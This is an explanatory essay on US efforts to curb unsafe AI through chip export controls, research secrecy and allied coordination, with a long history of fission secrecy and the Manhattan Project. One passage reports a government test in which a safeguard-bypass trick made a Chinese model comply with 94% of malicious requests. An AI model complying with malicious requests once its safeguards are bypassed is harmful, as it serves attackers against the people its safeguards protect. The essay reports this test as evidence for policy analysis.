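# US-led non-proliferation of unsafe AI: chip export controls, research secrecy and allied coordination

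## How a leading state could restrict unsafe AI

Non-proliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means preventing a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. In artificial intelligence, it describes the attempt by a leading state, currently the United States, to stop others from building unsafe AI. AI is unsafe in this sense if it could cause large-scale harm, through misuse or loss of human control, and its developer lacks adequate safeguards. This definition applies to AI from any country, but the main US measure so far, a set of export controls on advanced chips that began in October 2022, targets China. Whether a measure against a rival also makes AI safer, including the leader's own AI, is a separate question from whether it hurts the rival, and is harder to answer.

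### Chips, ideas and files

A developer needs chips, algorithms, data and skilled people to build a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. Chips supply compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year.

That supply depends on very few firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Chips are also physical objects, so customs officers can stop them, and each chip can work in only one data centre at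 a time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips with uranium for this reason.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that lets a developer get more from the same compute, and some of the best are short. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, drew on consultations with 20 experts. Some of them thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are easier to guard because they sit in a file on a server. Anyone who has the file can run the model at once. A stolen insight is useful only to a thief with chips, data and engineers, but that thief can also apply it to every later model.

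A leading state has three means of restriction, and they reach different things.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods and uses performance thresholds to define which chips are controlled. Sellers need government permission, called an export licence, to send a controlled item abroad or to a listed user. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make with US technology, so the US can limit what a factory in Taiwan ships to China. The law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. These controls mainly affect hardware that a rival does not yet have. They do not remove chips already delivered, and remote access lets a developer train over a network on chips in another country.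 Smuggling also undermines the controls. By Epoch AI's median estimate, it had supplied roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

Secrecy can protect what chip export controls don't cover. Companies can limit who knows a technique and secure their model weights, and a government can help or compel them to do so. But secrecy doesn't prevent independent discovery, and selling a product shows competitors that its capabilities are possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months. Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights or code by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Once a developer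 releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its weights, so secrecy can no longer restrict access to it.

Coordination with allies matters because several of the crucial suppliers are not American. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan apply the same restrictions, a rival cannot simply buy elsewhere. But a coalition does not bind states outside it.

These measures don't fully cover skilled people, who can move abroad and take their knowledge with them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the possibility of changing immigration law to attract experts to the leading countries and keep them there.

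### Effective compute

How much time can a chip advantage buy? The usual way to work it out is through effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

$$E = A \times C$$

Here C is the physical compute and A the efficiency. A developer that doubles A can train the same model on half the chips.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Take a rival with the same algorithms as the leader and one fifth of the hardware. To train what the leader can train today, it needs a fivefold gain in efficiency, and at that rate the wait is

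$$8 \times \log_2 5 \approx 19 \text{ months.}$$

This assumes that the rival's hardware stays fixed. If the rival could also enlarge its training runs fivefold a year, matching the frontier trend, it would reach the same point in about seven months. On these numbers, chip controls that completely froze the rival's hardware would delay it by roughly a year.

Leaks can erase that year of delay. Suppose the leader's researchers find a technique that triples efficiency and the rival obtains it at once. The rival was behind the leader's *original* model by a factor of 5 and needed 19 months to match it. Now it is behind by a factor of 5/3 and needs six months. The leader has the technique too, so the gap between the two countries stays the same. But if the original model was already dangerous, the rival can build its equivalent 13 months sooner. A lead over a rival is therefore different from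 the delay before a given capability spreads, and a policy can preserve one without preserving the other.

The eight-month figure is an older estimate, and newer ones differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a gain of about threefold a year from the falling price of running models, close to the older rate. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only 1.6-fold when he holds training data and model size fixed. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, which is close to a follower's situation. Its headline number, however, depends on weights that its author chose by judgement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author, Anson Ho,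 includes improvements made after the main training run and says his guess might be different on another day.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Wait to close a fivefold hardware gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 41 months |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (models of 2012–2023) | 2.8× | 19 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 18 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 8 months (28 to 5) |
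| MIRI | 60× | 5 months |

Ho's guess is probably the one to use for late 2026, because so much recent progress has come from work done after the main training run. That guess cuts the 19 months to eight. At every rate in the table, hardware restrictions delay a given capability but don't prevent it permanently.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, reports that most of the measured gains from algorithmic progress appear only in large training runs. An earlier estimate put a decade of progress at 22,000-fold, but the gain for a small run of about 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations could be as little as twentyfold. A rival with few chips would then get less out of the same ideas, including stolen ones. It is unclear how much this matters for a country with a fifth of the leader's hardware, because a fivefold gap is tiny compared with the range over which the effect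 appears, and the study extrapolates from runs far smaller than any frontier model's. The study is better evidence that small groups will struggle than that China will. A rival with fewer chips can also run fewer experiments, which use most of the compute at AI laboratories, so its own research may be slower than the industry average that the table assumes.

### The argument that a lead buys time for safety

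The safety case for restriction is that it preserves a lead, the lead gives the leader time before a rival catches up, and the leader can spend that time on testing and safeguards. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, firms in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks tighter controls on chips and distillation might secure the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company competes with the laboratories it wants to restrict, and the newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accuses it of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The argument still deserves to be judged on its merits, and each of its steps can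 fail.

Analysts disagree about whether restriction preserves a lead. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that three years of chip controls opened no durable gap and may have made the gap close sooner. Epoch AI's view is closer to Anthropic's. It holds that a laboratory with a tenth of the compute can narrow the gap several times over through distillation, but probably cannot close it. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a follower can stay close behind for years without overtaking, and a narrowing gap does not show how wide it would have been with free trade in chips. Any specific estimate of the lead in months does look fragile. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled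 the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks do not measure the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so Amodei's estimate may have been right when he gave it, but it is a weak basis for planning.

A country's lead over its rivals does not give each of its companies the same amount of time for safety work. If two American laboratories are a month apart, the leader has only a month before the other catches up, however far behind China is. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates one to three years for safety work if the US government secures the lead, but two to nine months if a leading company has only its own lead to use. Rivals may also try to shorten the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to answer a bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from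 cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Time gained too early may also be wasted. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case for tight controls depends on how near superintelligence is, because the controls also make American firms lose their position in world markets.

The weakest premise is that the leader will spend the time it gains on safety, which export controls do not require. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the purpose of current US policy as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own capabilities. In Washington, politicians and lobbyists often cite the race as a reason to regulate less. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in Lawfare, wants to beat China by innovation and not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations".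 Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the technology industry has promoted this argument. Barnett and Scher think that a US government project to win the race would leave "minimal time for caution". One possible failure they list is that a rushed developer does not align AI with human aims even though doing so turns out to be easy.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules now under discussion would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2% in the race, compared with its tenfold advantage in compute. If that is even roughly right, the United States already has enough of a lead to adopt the rules but lacks the will, which a larger lead would not create.

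The time might also be too short. Anthropic hopes for up to two years. Greenblatt's most cautious plan, which needs strong international cooperation, allows ten years, and Barnett and Scher think it will probably take years or decades to understand AI well enough to proceed safely.

### Controls on countries and controls on systems

Country-based controls depend on a buyer's location or a person's nationality, while safety-based controls depend on what a system can do and how well its developer guards it. Amodei calls for both in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. At home, qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others), and the government could block a model that failed. Abroad, a coalition of democracies would share chips among its members and deny them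 to adversaries. The domestic rules would turn the weakest premise of the argument into a legal duty, but the foreign measures could become law without them.

There is some evidence that a developer's country can serve as a rough proxy for the safety of its AI. In a US government test that Anthropic cites, testers used a well-known trick for getting past a model's safeguards. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek then complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American reference models complied with 8%. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. But chip controls based on country also cut off careful Chinese laboratories, while careless American ones can still buy as many chips as they can afford.

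Hendrycks and colleagues instead aim non-proliferation at terrorists and small pariah states, and rely on deterrence for the great powers. Under that scheme, China is a possible partner in tracking chips because, like the United States, it does not want terrorists to have a biological weapon.

Export controls were written to keep goods from foreigners, but a government can also use them to restrict particular AI systems at home, so the legal instrument alone does not determine which kind of control is being used. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, describes US authorities using export controls to decide which American models are available to the public, which go only to approved users and which are not released at all.

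## The physicists who tried to keep fission secret, 1939 to 1940

A few physicists, most of them refugees from fascism, were the first people to try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1939 they asked colleagues in several countries not to publish results on uranium, so that Germany could not use them. That attempt failed, but a narrower one succeeded in 1940.

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. If each split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor uses a slow, controlled chain reaction, and a bomb uses a very fast one.

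### Szilard's first attempt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for England, thought of the chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists share dangerous results only with others working on the nucleus in England, America and perhaps one or two more countries. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that the leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science, suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from his patent, and thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the physics, since none of the mechanisms he then had in mind could have worked. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" (Grace,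 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). Szilard predicted that people would think action premature until it was too late to act.

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, then in New York without a job, learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, had split uranium. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, that the possibility of a chain reaction ought to stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he and Rabi went to ask Fermi why, and Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a speculative danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the danger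 was real.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whom he thought likely to look for neutrons from fission. He said tentatively that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, that some scientists in New York were wondering whether to stop publication, and that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea of stopping publication. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

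Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the same neutrons at Columbia on 3 March, and Fermi's group soon confirmed them by another method. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. He disagreed but accepted the majority's wish. When he heard of the French paper, he argued that no secret was left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the *number* of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also expected the French to agree to secrecy if they could no longer see American results. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

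Szilard's friends acted without waiting for Pegram. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a detailed scheme to his old friend Halban. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them until publication was clearly harmless. Meanwhile, the manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

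The plan was well designed because it let a physicist claim a discovery without making it public. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft in Britain promised their support, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, and the organisers brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could make a bomb and that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

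The French refused, mostly for sensible reasons. As far as they knew, the scheme came from two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they could hardly believe that every laboratory would comply. Weart thinks that they would have found a letter from Fermi or Bohr more plausible. If others published first, Joliot's team would lose the credit and perhaps the money to develop nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb. They pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium, and that kind of bomb was a remote prospect. They also expected that manuscripts passed around four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Science Service, an American news agency, had wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had already found the neutrons that the French had just announced, so the secret seemed to be leaking from America. Joliot, who disliked secrecy on principle,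 sent the final answer: "my opinion is to publish now".

Pegram then released the Columbia papers. By Szilard's account, a misunderstanding contributed to this. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the results, and concluded that they were already widely known. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the French overestimate caught the attention of governments, whereas the Columbia estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look only barely possible. George Thomson warned the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart believes that the secrecy scheme had come "within an inch of success". That seems generous,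 since German chemists had discovered fission themselves. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) conclude in *Nuclear Fission* that the prospect of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although most physicists expected it to be a matter for the next generation. French silence might have delayed the German programme by some months, but it could not have hidden the subject.

### The Reference Committee

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany largely stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939. The United States was neutral, and its journals continued to publish fission research. President Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium in response to a letter from Albert Einstein that Szilard had helped draft, but the committee left censorship to the physicists. Szilard suggested to its chairman that young researchers should receive extra pay for withholding work, since they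 still had reputations to build.

He also withheld a paper of his own, in which he calculated that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work. He meant this partly as a threat, and proposed to tell the government that he would publish unless it asked him not to and acted on the research. Szilard intended his secrecy campaign to slow only Germany's research, and he wanted America's to go faster.

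In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that ordinary uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication by falsely implying that an official scheme for withholding papers already existed. Three weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley that described the first step of the same process. They had not noticed its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

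By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a better system. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and at a meeting of its research council he proposed a committee to censor American journals. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history known as the Smyth Report, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The resulting Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit ran its subcommittee on uranium. Although no law required anyone to take part, editors sent him doubtful papers, he circulated them among the members by post, and he then told the editors whether to print them. Harmless papers were published, and the rest went only to a limited number of researchers.

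The war explains much of the change. France was collapsing as Breit wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

The design of Breit's scheme also helped. He went to the journal editors, who could stop a dangerous paper even if its author had never heard of the scheme. He wrote as a member of a respected national body, and he needed the agreement of only one country because the British and French had already stopped publishing. He promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The 1939 scheme had offered priority too, but its members had to trust rivals abroad to keep withholding their papers.

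The committee's hardest work was brief, because most American physicists soon joined war projects and had little left to publish. Wellerstein traces how this voluntary system, which its founders had expected to be temporary, gradually became the army's secrecy of 1943. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* records that Szilard openly opposed army rules that barred scientists from discussing anything beyond their own tasks.

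### What the silence covered

There was never a single secret of the atomic bomb. Weart lists the main discoveries that led to it and separates those that physicists published from those they did not:

| Discovery | Date and country | In print at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Particles can make ordinary elements radioactive | 1934, France and Italy | Yes |
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938, Germany, with Denmark and Sweden | Yes |
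| Fission releases neutrons, two or three each time | March 1939, US and France | Yes |
| The rare isotope uranium-235 is the part that fissions | March 1939, US | Yes |
| A reactor will work, given a suitable material to slow the neutrons | June 1939 to February 1940, US, France, Germany and USSR | No |
| Carbon is a suitable material | Spring 1940, US | No |
| Reactors can make plutonium | Spring 1940, US | No |
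| Enough uranium-235 can be separated for a bomb | Spring 1940, UK | No |

Anyone who read the journals could therefore learn that a bomb was worth investigating. Secrecy covered part of the work needed to build one, and unevenly. Physicists in four countries independently worked out that a reactor was possible.

In a report of July 1940, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist in Berlin, also reached Turner's conclusion by using published papers (Walker 2005, *Eine Waffenschmiede?*). Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, attribute this to the McMillan and Abelson paper, which corrected his earlier thinking. The censors had stopped Turner's paper, which spelled out the danger, but not McMillan and Abelson's, which contained enough evidence for an expert to infer it.

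The last item in the table seems to have been the best-kept secret. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, took only a few days to show that a fairly small amount of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode. As far as Popp and colleagues can tell, no German physicist produced an equivalent analysis, although several could have done so. It is hard to credit this entirely to secrecy, since the right people could have worked out the result themselves in a few days.

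### Graphite and heavy water

Carbon's suitability is the item on Weart's list that people now use to argue for AI secrecy. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 most easily, so a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. In the spring of 1940 Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. When Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption, and Germany pursued heavy water but never had enough of it.

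Weart thought that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Aschenbrenner (2024) makes a stronger claim in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that calls for state-level security at American AI laboratories. He argues that Fermi's value would have exposed an error by Bothe, and that heavy water was "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

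Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and recalculated the measurements. Bothe placed a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite from the company Siemens and measured the diffusion length L, which describes how far neutrons travel before the material absorbs them. The absorption then follows from

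$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where N is the density of carbon atoms and σ<sub>s</sub> measures how strongly they scatter neutrons. Bothe obtained 9.2 millibarns, the unit for the effective target area of a nucleus. He then burned some of the graphite to find out how much of this came from impurities. The ash accounted for only 1.7, so he attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that no chain reaction could occur above 7.8. With an uncertainty of 1 in either direction, Bothe concluded that even the purest carbon would hardly do.

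Bothe had made two errors. Like Fermi, he used too low a value for σ<sub>s</sub>, and correcting it brings his 9.2 millibarns down to 7.7. He also missed the boron in his graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons very strongly, and most of it had escaped during the burning. Fermi burned American graphite in the same month and was just as puzzled to find less than half of the expected absorption in the ash. The absorption cross-section of pure carbon is about 3.2 millibarns, so Bothe's figure was too high for carbon but nearly right for his graphite, which was too impure for any practical reactor.

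The Germans discovered this without Fermi. By April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen had found about seven atoms of boron per million in the Siemens graphite. When Park and colleagues simulated pure carbon with Hanle's impurities added, the result agreed with Bothe's corrected data to within 1%. Bothe apparently never saw Hanle's findings directly. The German army distributed reports on a need-to-know basis, so its secrecy may have kept the correction from him. The army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but it still rejected carbon because it thought that making a purer grade was practically impossible.

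The best graphite comes from petroleum coke, and Germany's supply from America had ended in January 1940. Its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans were close to giving up on graphite themselves until, in the winter of 1941 to 1942, they found an exceptionally pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company. They then used hotter furnaces to remove other impurities and gave graphite the highest priority in the war economy. Park and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the improvement came from the coke and one third from the purification.

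Heavy water also had advantages. Popp and colleagues point out that the world's only large plant was in German-occupied Norway, and that Germany did not pay for deliveries from occupied countries. They think this was probably a strong influence on the army. A heavy-water reactor would also have been more compact, which suited a navy interested in submarines. Popp and colleagues' chronology is confusing, however, because they date the army's choice to May 1940 but say it rested on Bothe's measurement, which came eight months later.

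Fermi's figure was 3.0 millibarns, exactly what Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, had predicted in 1939. (Park and colleagues think that Fermi got so close to the true value through errors in his method.) If it had been published, Bothe would have had reason to think that Heisenberg was right and to suspect that his own graphite was impure. Germany might then have started looking for cleaner carbon in 1940, when it still expected a short war and was not yet so desperate for coke. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a little purer graphite that year, although he probably meant graphite from hotter furnaces, which do not remove boron. Secrecy may therefore have removed a small chance that Germany would find usable graphite, but it did not lead Germany to choose the wrong material, because heavy water was better than the graphite it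 had.

The choice of moderator did not decide the outcome either. Reed's (2025) review of Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* lists poor coordination, low priority, scarce resources, infighting and Allied attacks among the causes of the German project's failure. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, Walker's own explanation is that German officials and scientists did not believe they could build nuclear weapons in time for the war. Grace's 2015 report for MIRI, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, goes about as far as the evidence allows. It concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference, since the project was far behind for unrelated reasons.

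### What Flerov noticed

In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium occasionally splits without a neutron hitting it. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force at Voronezh, he searched foreign journals in the university library for responses to this discovery. He found none, and the best-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and that spring he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on Allied work, so his letter was at most one cause of the decision to start one.

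His reasoning was still sound. A censor can hide what a paper contains, but outsiders can still learn something when a busy field suddenly stops publishing. Breit's committee could hardly have prevented this by letting a few more harmless papers through, because the authors had left for war work.

Secrecy also added to the Allies' fear of a German bomb. They knew by April 1940 that Germany had set aside much of a Berlin institute for uranium research, but they did not know how little came of it. In 1942 the German army handed the project to a civilian ministry because the project would not decide the war. The Allies were then expanding their own effort, and Reed reports Walker's argument that fear of a German bomb motivated them.

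### How far the case applies to AI

The most obvious difference between fission research in 1939 and AI research is the number of people involved. In March 1939 only two groups, at Columbia and in Paris, were running the decisive experiment, and many of the physicists knew one another, but they still could not agree on secrecy. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people at AI laboratories had access to the most important secrets. He thinks that only dozens at each laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, and that firms could isolate and monitor them. He compares AI laboratories with trading firms, which have kept their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. Such measures might reduce the number of people who know a technique to something like the 1939 level, but employers would have to impose rules that Szilard could only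 request.

Commercial motives both help and hinder secrecy in AI. A physicist in 1939 gained credit and funding by publishing, and Breit could satisfy much of that wish by promising publication later. An AI company profits from keeping a technique to itself, which gives it a reason for silence that Joliot lacked. But a scheme like Szilard's would have it share manuscripts with other American laboratories, including its rivals. Protection against foreign spies also takes time, and Aschenbrenner notes that a security measure that slows a laboratory by 10% may be bad for the company even if it is good for the country. Breit's method would also be hard to copy, because companies can release results without going through a journal editor.

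Secrecy about AI would begin, as it did in 1940, after much of the important knowledge was already public. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that until a couple of years before he wrote, AI researchers published nearly everything, including the basic method of training transformers on internet text. A government could now protect only later techniques, and the publication of McMillan and Abelson's paper shows how hard it is to recognise which result will matter to an expert abroad.

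Germany's experience with graphite suggests that controlling materials can matter more than controlling knowledge. Germany learned why its graphite had failed but still could not make purer graphite, so knowing carbon's true absorption was of little use. The case for secrecy is stronger for AI, because a better algorithm improves the output of whatever chips a rival already has.

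## Nuclear secrecy and the attempted uranium monopoly, 1942 to 1949

From 1942 the United States tried to control the knowledge and material needed to build an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the first bombs, replaced the physicists' voluntary censorship with military secrecy. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, also set out to buy up the world's uranium, for which he needed Britain's help. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

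### Compartments and spies

Groves relied on compartmentalisation, the rule that each person learns only what their job requires. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and most did not know what they were helping to make. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia where the senior scientists could talk freely. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes Oppenheimer's rules as an attempt to compromise between the complete exchange most of the scientists preferred and what Groves wanted.

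Secrecy meant to keep knowledge from rivals could also endanger the project's own workers. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found the staff keeping uranium solution in large tanks. They did not know that, once the uranium was more highly enriched, too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a far smaller amount is dangerous in water, which slows the neutrons. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the engineers changed the plant.

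Secrecy also failed to keep the knowledge from the Soviet Union. Agents handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to an official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Officials writing in 1944 believed they had stopped every serious attempt at espionage, Aftergood (2014) reports in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

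At least three Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British contingent, passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, another physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied more. None of them knew about the other two. Most Soviet sources were volunteers who acted from political conviction, so there was often no recruiter for security officers to catch. Compartmentalization works best against people at the edge of a project, but Fuchs worked in the Theoretical Division, where he could hardly do his job without knowing the design.

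OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The device the Soviets tested in 1949 was virtually identical to the one the Americans had tested in New Mexico in July 1945. German and Japanese spies never got into the project. This difference probably had less to do with Groves's security rules than with the many Americans and Britons who sympathised with the Soviet Union.

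### The Combined Development Trust

Foreign physicists could work out much of the science themselves, but they needed uranium. Before the war its main industrial use was in a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it and most thought it rare, as Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. If it was rare, a government might be able to corner the supply.

Groves's staff first reviewed tens of thousands of documents on ore deposits in more than fifty countries, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into another bomb material. To hide the spending from Congress, officials moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

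The most important mine was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. The Congo supplied 68% of the uranium that the Manhattan Project acquired, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. Belgium agreed to a contract for ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide, according to a note in the State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*. Brazil and the Netherlands promised to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union. Groves described the aim as exclusive control of all deposits worldwide. After the war the Combined Policy Committee, through which Washington and London managed their atomic partnership, approved this aim again "at least until some arrangement of a wider character could be reached", according to State Department records.

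Accounts of the Trust often credit it with 97% of the world's uranium. Groves's own claim was narrower. On 3 December 1945 he set out the position in a secret letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*:

| Supply | Share held by the Trust's countries | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | Not given |
| Large low-grade uranium deposits, ready for early development | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
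| Large low-grade uranium deposits, ten or more years ahead and at any cost | 35% (United States and India) | Soviet Union and Argentina |
| Thorium | About 65% (India and Brazil) | Not given |

The 97% figure therefore applied only to that moment, and Groves expected it to fall. He also wrote that complete control was impossible. He assumed that an atomic project could work with 100 tons of uranium, about 1% of what the Manhattan Project acquired, so a rival would not need a large share of the world's supply.

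Keeping the bomb project secret sometimes conflicted with denying uranium to other countries. Early in 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered several hundred pounds of uranium compounds in the United States, and American officials refused. Groves had the refusal reversed because it would have hinted at the project. He also hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, thinks the small amount made little difference.

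### Groves's forecast

Between September and November 1945, Groves gave three estimates of how long the monopoly would last. In September he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that a Soviet project conducted in complete secrecy would take 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter".

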